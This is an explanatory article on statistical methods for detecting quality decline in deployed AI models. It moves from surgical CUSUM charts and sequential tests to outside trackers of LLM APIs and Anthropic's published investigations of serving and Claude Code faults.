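Surgeons face this problem because the best of them often operate on the sickest patients. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, solved it by making each score depend on the patient's expected risk p. The chart compares the hypothesis that the odds of failure are as expected with the hypothesis that they have multiplied by R. Each score is the logarithm of how much more likely the outcome is under the second hypothesis:

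failure: W = ln( R / (1 − p + R·p) )

success: W = ln( 1 / (1 − p + R·p) )

For the coding assistant, p comes from a difficulty estimate for each task. If R = 2, the odds of failure double. An easy task's failure rate would rise from an expected 20% to 33.3%. A failure is then 1.67 times as likely, so it adds ln(1.67) = 0.51. A hard task's failure rate would rise from 60% to 75%, so a failure is only 1.25 times as likely and adds ln(1.25) = 0.22.

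| | Task fails | Task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task (20% expected failures) | +0.51 | −0.18 |
| Hard task (60% expected failures) | +0.22 | −0.47 |

Doubling the odds of failure would lower the assistant's success rate from 70% to about 56%. A drop to 62% corresponds to R = 1.5, so a team that wants to catch a drop of that size should use that value. The next table shows a week's total score with R = 1.5 under two of the original explanations of the 124 successes.

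| What happened in week two | Sum of scores, same 30% risk for every task | Sum of scores, adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| More hard tasks, same assistant | +2.9 | −3.3 |
| Same mix, assistant worse on everything | +2.9 | +3.4 |

The unadjusted chart climbs equally in both cases, while the adjusted chart climbs only in the one where the assistant gets worse. The adjusted chart would also climb after a stricter check or a concept shift, since these also produce more failures than the difficulty estimates predict.

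Steiner and colleagues tried their chart on 6,994 heart operations at one British centre from 1992 to 1998. They estimated each patient's risk of dying within 30 days from a standard score that combines factors such as age and kidney function, and the estimates ranged from 2.5% to 86%. Trainee surgeons had a death rate of 2.5%, compared with 6.6% overall, and a chart that didn't adjust for these risks signalled in 1995 that they were unusually good. An unadjusted chart for one experienced surgeon signalled in late 1994 that the death rate had risen. Both signals disappeared after adjusting for risk, because the trainees had lower-risk patients and the experienced surgeon had higher-risk ones.

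The adjustment depends on accurate risk estimates. The standard score leaves out lung disease and how difficult a patient's arteries are to operate on, and a surgeon could make the results look better by overrating the subjective parts of the risk. Even a correct alarm shows only that more patients died than expected, and the cause may be poor care after the operation rather than the surgeon. Steiner and colleagues therefore recommend that an independent expert review the deaths that led to the alarm. They also warn against constantly updating the baseline with recent results, because this can hide a gradual decline.

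If performance improves, the old baseline becomes too lenient and a later decline takes longer to show up. Steiner and colleagues run a second chart to detect improvement and re-estimate the failure rate when that chart signals. This matters for AI products, which often improve between updates.

### Fewer false alarms or faster detection

A chart's *average run length* is the average number of cases before it signals. It should be long while nothing has changed and short after a decline. Raising the limit h makes false alarms rarer but also slows detection. Steiner and colleagues' limit of 4.5 gives a false alarm about once every 9,600 patients, or roughly every nine years at that centre. The same chart detects a doubling of the odds of death after about 215 patients. A chart that adds up actual minus expected deaths needs 485 at the same false-alarm rate.

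The coding team's choices, calculated with a standard approximation, look like this:

| Limit h | Tasks between false alarms | Tasks needed to detect a fall from 70% to 62% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 1,300 | about 140 |
| 4 | about 4,000 | about 200 |
| 5 | about 11,000 | about 260 |

Each step up in the limit roughly triples the time between false alarms and adds only about 60 tasks to the detection delay. At 200 tasks a week, a limit of 4 means a false alarm every 20 weeks and detection in about a week. These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the expected failure rates are exactly right and the tasks are independent.

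### Why daily testing soon raises a false alarm

If a team runs an ordinary significance test every morning on the previous day's results instead of using a chart, false alarms add up over the days just as they do over 20 skills. When nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks, 79% after a month and 99% after three months, and the first arrives after 20 days on average.

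Testing all the results so far each day, instead of only the latest day's, makes the tests overlap, but the chance of a false alarm still grows with repeated testing. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated 1,000 streams of results with a constant average and recomputed an ordinary lower confidence bound as the data arrived. The bound had a 10% chance of error at any one moment, but the share of streams in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%. A Bonferroni correction over time is valid but makes real declines harder to detect. One version allows the i-th test an error probability of about 0.6 · 0.05 / i², so with one test a day, a result on day 30 would need a p-value below about 0.00003 to raise an alarm.

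*Anytime-valid* tests avoid this, because they keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level δ, however often the team looks. One such test tracks the money of an imaginary gambler, who starts with one dollar and bets before each task that the assistant will fail, at odds that are fair if the failure rate is 30%. A failure multiplies the money by 1.27 and a success multiplies it by 0.89. If the failure rate really is 30% or less, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the probability that the money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1/20, or 5%. The team can therefore check the balance after every task and raise an alarm if it reaches 20 dollars. If the failure rate rises to 38%, the balance reaches 20 dollars after about 200 tasks.

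Podkopaev and Ramdas use the same mathematics to build bounds that hold at all times at once. They calculate an upper bound on the old failure rate from a stored sample and a lower bound on the current rate, which they update with every result. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance, so changes too small to matter don't trigger it. But if the coding team set the tolerance at five points, the gambler would need about 1,500 tasks instead of 200 to detect the same fall to 62%.

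When performance may drift gradually, the test tracks the average failure rate since monitoring began, so a long good period can delay the alarm. Suppose the coding assistant succeeds on 70% of tasks for ten weeks and then on 62%. With a tolerance of five points, the average since the start won't fall below 65% for almost 17 more weeks, even with unlimited data. One remedy is to start a new test every week and raise an alarm when any of them signals, but this weakens the guarantee. With δ at 5%, false alarms come at least 20 weeks apart on average, but one will eventually occur. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proposes another detector of this kind and shows that its expected delay shrinks as the harm grows.

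All these tests need graded results, which may be scarce. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to grade most of the cases and a few human labels to correct that model's errors. The estimate is the failure rate according to the model grader on the cases without human labels, plus the average difference between the human and model grades on the cases with both. This estimate is right on average however poor the model grader is, but a good grader makes it more precise.

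The researchers tested this on a small language model that answered questions, with one human label and 15 model-graded cases at each step. From step 200, they created a difficulty shift by giving it questions that a larger model had also failed. The average failure rate passed the allowed limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 with human labels alone. With a stronger grader, GPT-4.1, it came at about step 460. By default, the researchers accepted a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a team that accepted less risk would wait longer for an alarm. The alarm was correct that the failure rate had passed the limit, but the model had not changed, so an operator who treated the alarm as evidence of degradation would have been wrong.

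### Estimating accuracy without any graded results

Some outcomes arrive months late, as when a lender waits to see who defaults. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate accuracy from the inputs and the model's outputs. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) start with a period when they know the model's accuracy. If the model was right 70% of the time, they find the confidence level that 70% of its answers exceeded. If only 62% of its answers exceed that level in a later period, they estimate its accuracy at 62%. On various image and text data, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

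The same paper proves that no method of this kind can work for every shift. After a concept shift, such as the payment provider's new interface, users may send the same requests in both weeks and the assistant may give the same answers. Any estimate would then stay the same, although the true success rate had fallen. Unlabelled data are enough to work out a model's accuracy only with an assumption about the shift that determines the right answers to the new inputs.

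Knowing that the shift is one of two common types, but not which one, isn't enough to estimate accuracy either. Suppose half of all messages are spam, and a filter flags any message with a certain phrase. The phrase appears in 90% of spam and 30% of other messages, so the filter is right 80% of the time. Now the share of messages with the phrase rises from 60% to 78%. If a message with the phrase is as likely to be spam as before, and so is a message without it (covariate shift), the filter's accuracy falls to about 78%. If spam has grown to 80% of messages but the phrase is as common as before in both spam and other messages (*label shift*), its accuracy rises to 86%. The inputs are the same in both cases, so a method that estimates accuracy correctly in one must be wrong in the other.

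Leest and colleagues show how much error a wrong assumption about drift can add to a performance estimate. Without current labels, they estimated the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. Reweighting assumes that the customers changed. Optimal transport, which matches new records to old ones, assumes that only the recording of their data changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

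| What really happened | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A failed join recorded active customers as inactive | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was very good when its assumption held and worse than doing nothing when it didn't.

Another approach measures disagreement between models. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, train a classifier whose last layer is partly random, so they can draw many slightly different versions of it. They raise an alarm when the version that disagrees most with the average prediction does so more often than it did on normal data. The method is designed to avoid alarms when inputs change harmlessly, but its guarantees also depend on assumptions about the shift. *Bridging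 Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that estimates drawn only from the monitored model become less reliable under shift because that model's predictions are biased, and adds a second model for guidance.

With a few labels, monitoring depends much less on assumptions. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a method that estimates performance without labels during gradual shifts, then picks cases for people to label. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), which covers classifiers that return a set of possible answers, also recommends a labelled audit of the new data when the shift could be of any kind.

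### Monitoring plans for medical devices

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published non-binding draft guidance on medical devices that contain AI. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes its central recommendation that "manufacturers should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan" to identify and respond to changes. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* explains that the agency treats such plans, along with methods for collecting and analysing data, as part of a manufacturer's quality system.

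According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA asked the public on 30 September 2025 how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use, with comments due by 1 December. It also asked for practical ways to identify and manage "data drift". MedTech Dive reported that the agency listed changes in clinical practice, patients, data inputs, hospital infrastructure and user behaviour as possible causes. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports the agency's view that current assessments rely mainly on past data and fixed benchmarks, which don't predict well how a device will behave in a changing hospital. The agency was recommending monitoring plans while still asking which methods work.

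Hospitals also have to wait for outcomes. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, concludes that alarms that need labelled outcomes suit scheduled audits better than live monitoring. Surgeons have used outcome charts for decades, but the charts' readability is still a problem. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, stress that a monitoring tool must be understandable to surgeons as well as statistically rigorous. Steiner and Woodall suggest showing surgeons the simple chart of expected minus actual deaths while the risk-adjusted CUSUM generates the alarms in the background.

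## Outside measurements of deployed language models

Customers of a service usually can't search its logs, rerun stored tasks on an old version or label live requests, as its operator can. They can only send requests to the public service, look at the answers and repeat this later. If they send the same tasks each time and score them by the same rule, harder tasks and changed scoring can't explain a drop. They still have to work out whether the service changed or the drop was due to chance, and if it changed, whether it got worse. The best-known outside measurements have had trouble with both.

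### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4, both of which OpenAI offered through its API. One test asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that the March snapshot was right 97.6% of the time and the June snapshot 2.4%. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save money, and the result seemed to confirm it.

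The study ran the same questions on two fixed versions at a low temperature, and chance can't explain the 95-point gap. But all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested the same versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so the apparent loss of skill was mostly a change in the model's usual answer. GPT-3.5, an older model, had switched in the opposite direction.

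Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, in a revision that AI as Normal Technology dates to 1 August and describes as a response to the critique. On the expanded set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June snapshot called about 99% of all the numbers composite, so its score is roughly what it would get by always giving the same answer. The March score is harder to reconcile with the critique. If the March snapshot still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right, but Narayanan and Kapoor found that it almost always got composites wrong.

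A difference in difficulty probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every composite with a factor below 30 so that the models couldn't take shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. The March snapshot could recognise such numbers. It noted that 16,450 was even and answered that it wasn't prime. For 19,997, it listed 33 primes to try as divisors, then answered that none of them worked without showing any division. A model that identifies the obvious composites and labels everything else prime would score about the same as the March snapshot.

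The size and even the direction of the change therefore depend on which numbers the test includes. The last row of the table is calculated from the two halves of the revised test.

| Numbers in the test | March snapshot | June snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 primes and 500 random composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Every whole number from 1,000 to 20,000 | about 73% | about 89% |

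Only 11% of the whole numbers in that range are prime, so a model that nearly always answers "composite" scores well on them. The same two snapshots would show a 16-point improvement if tested on those numbers.

The revised study also found a decline that a changed guess can't explain. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 becomes 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 becomes 1. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 500 questions about how many happy numbers a short range contained, with correct answers from 0 to 4. Its accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June snapshot wrote only 10 characters on average, compared with about 2,160 for the March snapshot. Without the request to reason, the March snapshot scored about 27% and the June snapshot about 32%, so the decline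 came from the June snapshot not following that instruction.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which is so expensive that developers don't repeat it, while cheaper, later fine-tuning affects which capabilities the model displays. That October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) wrote that users needed slightly different prompts to bring the capability out. Even if they are right, a customer whose program kept sending the old prompt got worse answers to the same questions, which is degradation. They accept that such a change can break a working product.

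Part of the apparent decline came from scoring. In a programming test, the June snapshot surrounded its code with extra text, and the study counted an answer as correct only if it ran exactly as written. A reader's comment at AI as Normal Technology cites the paper's figures with that text removed, which show the share of correct answers rising from 50% in March to 70% in June.

The study also couldn't reveal a secret downgrade, because OpenAI had published the two snapshots as separate versions and customers could keep calling the March one for a few months.

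### Detecting a change without grading answers

Customers who request a model snapshot by its dated name expect it to stay the same. They can check this without grading any answers by comparing the service's current and earlier outputs on the same prompt.

Frequent benchmarking is an expensive way to monitor a deployed model. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method. Before a language model generates a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called *log probabilities*. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

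These numbers vary slightly between identical calls, largely because of the batching described earlier. The researchers therefore repeat the call several times in each of two periods and compare the averages:

S = (1/n) · Σ |āᵢ(now) − āᵢ(before)|

Here āᵢ is the average log probability of token i, and n is the number of different tokens that appeared. A permutation test that shuffles the calls between the two periods shows whether S is larger than expected by chance.

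They tested the method on five small open-weight models, each in 58 deliberately altered versions. It distinguished altered from unaltered models with an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions. On average, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, running the algebra test every hour for a year would cost $332, and running the one-letter test would cost 14 cents.

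Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) from 10 providers, hourly for more than four months. They flagged a change only when S was both at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and greater than 1.0. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. This strict rule should keep false alarms rare, but it misses the subtle changes the method could detect in the laboratory.

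The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be especially stable because the weights are public. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none, although about six would be expected at the average rate. The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed any particular change.

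A detected change may not be a decline, because S measures only how much the output has changed. A repaired bug, a safety update and a cheaper compressed model could all raise it by the same amount. On one endpoint at the provider Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. In experiments by Kübler and colleagues, 8-bit compression changed nearly 9% of a model's verdicts without measurably lowering its accuracy.

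The service can also get worse without S changing. The method checks only the first token of the reply to a one-letter prompt, so it would miss a setting that cuts long answers short or a fault that appears only in long sessions. It tests the API, not the products built on it. In 2025, modified system prompts reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the X platform three times, and a tracker connected to xAI's API would probably have missed the changes. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities.

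Suppose the coding assistant uses a model on one of these endpoints, and S jumps between the assistant's 70% week and its 62% week. At the average rate, a change would fall in any given fortnight by coincidence only about 3% of the time, so the jump deserves attention. But the new version might be better and the tasks harder, so the team should rerun its stored tasks if it has results from before the change.

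Services that hide their log probabilities need another approach. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, published in February, use only the tokens that come back. They look for *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. If a tiny change in the model raises one token's score by d, the chance of choosing it at temperature T becomes

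P = σ(d / T)

At a temperature of 0.01, a shift of 0.01 moves the split from 50–50 to 73–27, which a few dozen calls can reveal. At a temperature of 1, the same shift moves it only to 50.25–49.75, which would take hundreds of thousands of calls to detect. If one token is clearly ahead, a low temperature hides the shift because the model gives the same answer before and after. The researchers prove that as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become undetectable on ordinary prompts and increasingly easy to detect on border inputs.

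Border inputs were easy to find. The researchers send random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer, which took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the services they tried. Later they send the same prompts again and compare the answers. They demonstrated the method on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. In tests on altered models, it performed about as well as methods that use log probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of earlier methods that use only tokens.

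It raises the same question about what a change means. At temperature zero, a near-tie gives varying answers mainly because of small numerical differences between calls. If a provider adopted the deterministic calculations that Thinking Machines Lab proposed, the tie would always break the same way. The method would probably report a change, even though the model's weights and typical quality were the same.

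### A claimed daily rhythm in GPT-4o

Users often suspect that models get worse at busy times of day. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for such a pattern in an August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. Every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, they sent it the same German Physics Olympiad question ten times, making 6,930 calls in total. The model had to judge whether each of four statements about two batteries and two bulbs was correct, and it earned a quarter of a point for each right judgment.

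The average score was 0.632, with no significant trend over the three months (p = 0.303). The lack of a significant trend is the study's firmest result. A full week's average comes from 560 calls and has a standard error of about 0.011, so a lasting drop of 0.05 would have been obvious. The snapshot didn't degrade on this question, but one question can't show that it was stable at everything.

Tschisgale and Wulff instead emphasise that about 20% of the variance in performance is periodic. They used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into waves of different frequencies and measures the strength of each. Six waves passed their significance threshold, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. Together these would make scores vary by up to 0.139 between the best and worst times. The researchers suggest that providers may save computing power when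 their servers are busy, for instance by sending requests to compressed models.

The noise in averages of ten runs leaves little room for such a rhythm. Single scores had a standard deviation of 0.260. If nothing but chance were at work, the ten-run averages would have a variance of

0.260² / 10 ≈ 0.0068

The total variance of those averages was about 0.0069. The study doesn't report this figure, but the six waves' powers add up to 0.0014, which it gives as 20.3% of the total. Chance alone therefore accounts for nearly all of the variance, leaving perhaps 1 to 3% for real changes of any kind. With about 700 averages, sampling error might raise that share to 13%, but is unlikely to raise it to 20%.

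The 20% probably comes from how the study chose the waves. It tested about 87 frequencies, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, and did not correct for the number of tests. Pure noise would produce about four significant waves on average, and six or more about a quarter of the time. Because only strong waves pass the test, a wave that passed in pure noise would appear to explain about 3.5% of the variance with the study's settings, and six would appear to explain about 21%.

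The periods also match a daily rhythm poorly. There is no significant wave at 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff argue that a daily rhythm which differs between weekdays and weekends would instead produce waves at 21.0 and 28.0 hours. They found one at 21.0 hours, but the other was at 30.9. They explain the 9.6-hour wave as a 12-hour rhythm that also differs between weekdays and weekends, for which they expect periods near 10.6 and 9.2 hours. The correct figures are 12.9 and 11.2 hours, which leaves the 9.6-hour wave unexplained.

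GPT-4o may still do slightly better at some hours than at others, and Anthropic suspects that pass rates vary with the time of day. A simpler test would be to choose two of the eight daily measurement times in advance and compare the averages of all their scores. Each average would rest on nearly 870 calls, so a difference of about 0.025 would be significant. The study plots the averages for all eight times but compares them by eye.

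### Marginlab's daily coding runs

The closest outside equivalent of the coding team's weekly success rate is a tracker run by Marginlab, which tests Claude Code every day on tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a collection of real software problems. The online user qwesr123 writes in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* that the tracker is meant to detect statistically significant degradations. Faults that Anthropic reported in September 2025 prompted the project. The tracker always uses the latest release of Claude Code, so it covers changes to the harness as well as to the model. Users experience the combined effect, but the pass rate alone can't show whether the harness or the model changed.

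In early 2026, when the tracker was following the model Opus 4.5, it showed a pass rate of 54% over 655 runs, against a baseline of 58%, and labelled the fall significant. If the baseline is exactly right, the standard error is

√( 0.58 × 0.42 / 655 ) ≈ 1.9 points

The fall is then 2.1 standard errors, with a two-sided p-value of 0.04, so it is barely significant at the usual 5% level. If the unrounded figure were 54.4%, the fall would be 1.9 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed.

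The baseline also has sampling error, because it comes from a limited number of runs. If it rested on another 655 runs, the standard error of the difference would be 2.7 points and the p-value 0.14. For the fall to stay significant, the baseline would need about 6,500 runs, or more than four months at the tracker's 50 runs a day. The tracker also compares daily, weekly and monthly rates and updates them every day. Even for only three tests, a Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.017, and repeating the tests daily makes a false alarm more likely. By this method, the verdict holds only if the baseline is exact or nearly so and Marginlab ran the test once.

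The same data might contain stronger evidence, though. The formula treats every run as a new task drawn at random. If the tracker repeats the same 50 tasks each day, the choice of tasks no longer adds variation, and only run-to-run variation remains. If 11.5% of results flip between identical runs, as in the WatchPoint experiment, the standard error of the 54% would be about 0.9 points. A 4-point fall would then be three standard errors of the difference, even against a baseline of only 655 runs. This assumes that runs on the same day are independent, which they may not be if the servers are slow or a new release has a bug. Comparing each task's pass rate before and after would be more informative than comparing the totals.

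Members of Anthropic's Claude Code team said at the time that a harness fault was introduced on 26 January and that they rolled it back on 28 January. A fault that short is unlikely to account for the whole fall. The fall from 58% to 54% amounts to about 26 extra failures in 655 runs. To cause all of them in two or three days of testing, the fault would have had to lower the pass rate on those days by 17 to 26 points.

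*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the thresholds that the tracker later used for a newer model. The table compares them with those from the ordinary formula at a 55% pass rate.

| Recent runs | Tracker's threshold | Formula, exact baseline | Formula, baseline with equally many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (one day) | 13.8 points | 13.8 points | 19.5 points |
| 350 (one week) | 4.8 points | 5.2 points | 7.4 points |
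| 1,400 (four weeks) | 2.3 points | 2.6 points | 3.7 points |

The tracker's thresholds are no higher than they would be if the baseline were known exactly, so they seem to leave out the baseline's error. A single day's result is little use for detecting anything short of a collapse. Even with an exact baseline, detecting a true fall from 58% to 54% with 80% power takes about 1,200 runs, or 24 days. A week-long fault would probably end before the monthly figure showed it.

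The tracker also records tokens, cost, running time and tool calls. These can change before the pass rate does, since an agent may still solve the same tasks but need many more steps. A sudden rise in tool calls after a new release would be a good reason to rerun the tasks on the previous release, if Marginlab can still install it and call the same model.

Marginlab can test only what Anthropic serves to its own account. Anthropic runs A/B tests on Claude Code, so other users may get a different version on the same day. A provider could also recognise a public benchmark and give those requests special treatment, though there is no evidence that Anthropic has done this. Chauvin and colleagues raise the same possibility for their one-letter prompts, but they think it could create detectable inconsistencies, and that discovery would damage the provider's reputation more than undisclosed updates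 would.

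## Company investigations of reported declines

A model's provider knows which machine produced each answer, which release was running and what engineers changed that week, while outsiders see only the answers. Anthropic has published two detailed investigations of reported declines, and OpenAI has published one. A Codex user later found a fault that OpenAI's investigation had missed.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic in 2025

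In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company could not at first distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in user feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent, and found three faults in the systems that serve the models.

The routing fault began first, on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 started going to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a context of one million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share of misrouted requests reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

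On 25 August, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips began to corrupt answers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply. At about the same time, Anthropic released a rewrite of the code that picks each token. The rewrite removed a workaround from December 2024 that had hidden a deeper bug without the engineers knowing. The bug made a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens sometimes return completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

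Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because so few requests were misrouted. If misrouted requests always failed on a service that normally succeeds 70% of the time, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the overall success rate by 0.56 points. An 80% chance of detecting that drop between two periods would require more than 100,000 tasks in each. The real drop was surely smaller, since Claude still answered those requests and, as Anthropic notes, often recovers from isolated mistakes. A benchmark run only on correctly configured servers would not detect the routing fault, however many tasks it included. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

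The routing fault affected some users much more than the overall rate suggests, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, while others saw nothing wrong, so the complaints contradicted each other. Engineers could not easily check them, because Anthropic's privacy rules make it harder for them to read conversations that users haven't reported.

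Comparing platforms could have helped customers identify the faults, since Claude is also available through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the TPU faults affected neither. If a customer had sent the same tasks to Sonnet 4 through Anthropic and through Google on 31 August, the model and the difficulty would have been the same, so a large gap in performance would have pointed to the serving system.

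Anthropic's evidence for the token-selection bug varies by model. Its engineers confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and had a short program that reproduced the wrong results but gave correct ones on ordinary processors. For Opus 3, they had user reports consistent with the bug. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were running.

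The dates of the complaints were also evidence, since negative reports jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change. Nobody at Anthropic made the connection at first because the change looked routine. Willison (2025) quotes an early notice in which the company correctly blamed a software rollout for 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1. But one real fault may not explain all the complaints, and the routing fault had by then been active for more than three weeks. Anthropic finished repairing the routing on its own platforms by 16 September, six weeks after the fault began.

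Anthropic fixed the problem by switching to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens. This changed the models' output slightly, and the company warned that a few customers might need to adjust their settings.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic gives these dates for the three harness changes behind the complaints about Claude Code:

| Change | In effect | How Anthropic identified it as harmful |
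|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning level lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | User complaints |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Engineers reproduced it after more than a week |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Removing lines from the prompt and rerunning evaluations |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning level from high to medium because, at the high level, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. Its tests had shown that the medium level was much faster and slightly less capable, and the company explained the change in a message inside the program. Most users kept the new default, but enough users complained that Anthropic reversed the change.

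Anthropic introduced the deletion bug while trying to make idle sessions quicker to resume. If a user had been away for more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, but it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd uses of tools. The bug also prevented the service from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

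Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's staff. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested a public build. The bug had also passed code reviews and automated tests. When Anthropic later ran its AI review tool on the faulty code changes, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the related code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

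The evidence against the length instruction is weaker. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task required more. The 3% drop appeared in one evaluation from the broader set, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations or tasks the set contained. The worst of many results is sometimes due to chance, though chance is less likely to produce the same drop in two models. If the drop was three percentage points and 14% of verdicts differed between the versions, as in the coding team's rerun, a paired test would need about 1,200 tasks to detect it 80% of the time. But removing an instruction has little downside, so Anthropic had good reason to do so without waiting for stronger evidence.

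Some complaints don't fit these causes. VentureBeat reports that on 12 April an account called BridgeMind posted that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its hallucination benchmark, and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. By that date Anthropic had restored the reasoning level and fixed the bug, and it had not yet added the length instruction. If the retest ran in the two days before the post, or through the API, none of the three changes can explain the result. Chance might explain it, depending on how many tasks each run had. A 15-point gap would have a p-value of 0.17 with 30 tasks per run, and about 0.0004 with 200. If the retest used different tasks, the two scores aren't comparable.

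An earlier change may also have contributed. Fortune (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, responded to the controversy by pointing to "adaptive thinking", which arrived with Opus 4.6 in early February and leaves more decisions about reasoning to the model. A user who compared April with January was therefore comparing two models as well as two versions of the harness.

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, who audited 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, she found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first and was reasoning less deeply. Such logs record what the model did but not whether it succeeded, and they can't rule out a change in the tasks. Still, a competent agent would normally research more before editing when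 tasks get harder, so the shift fits a decline in the system better than harder tasks.

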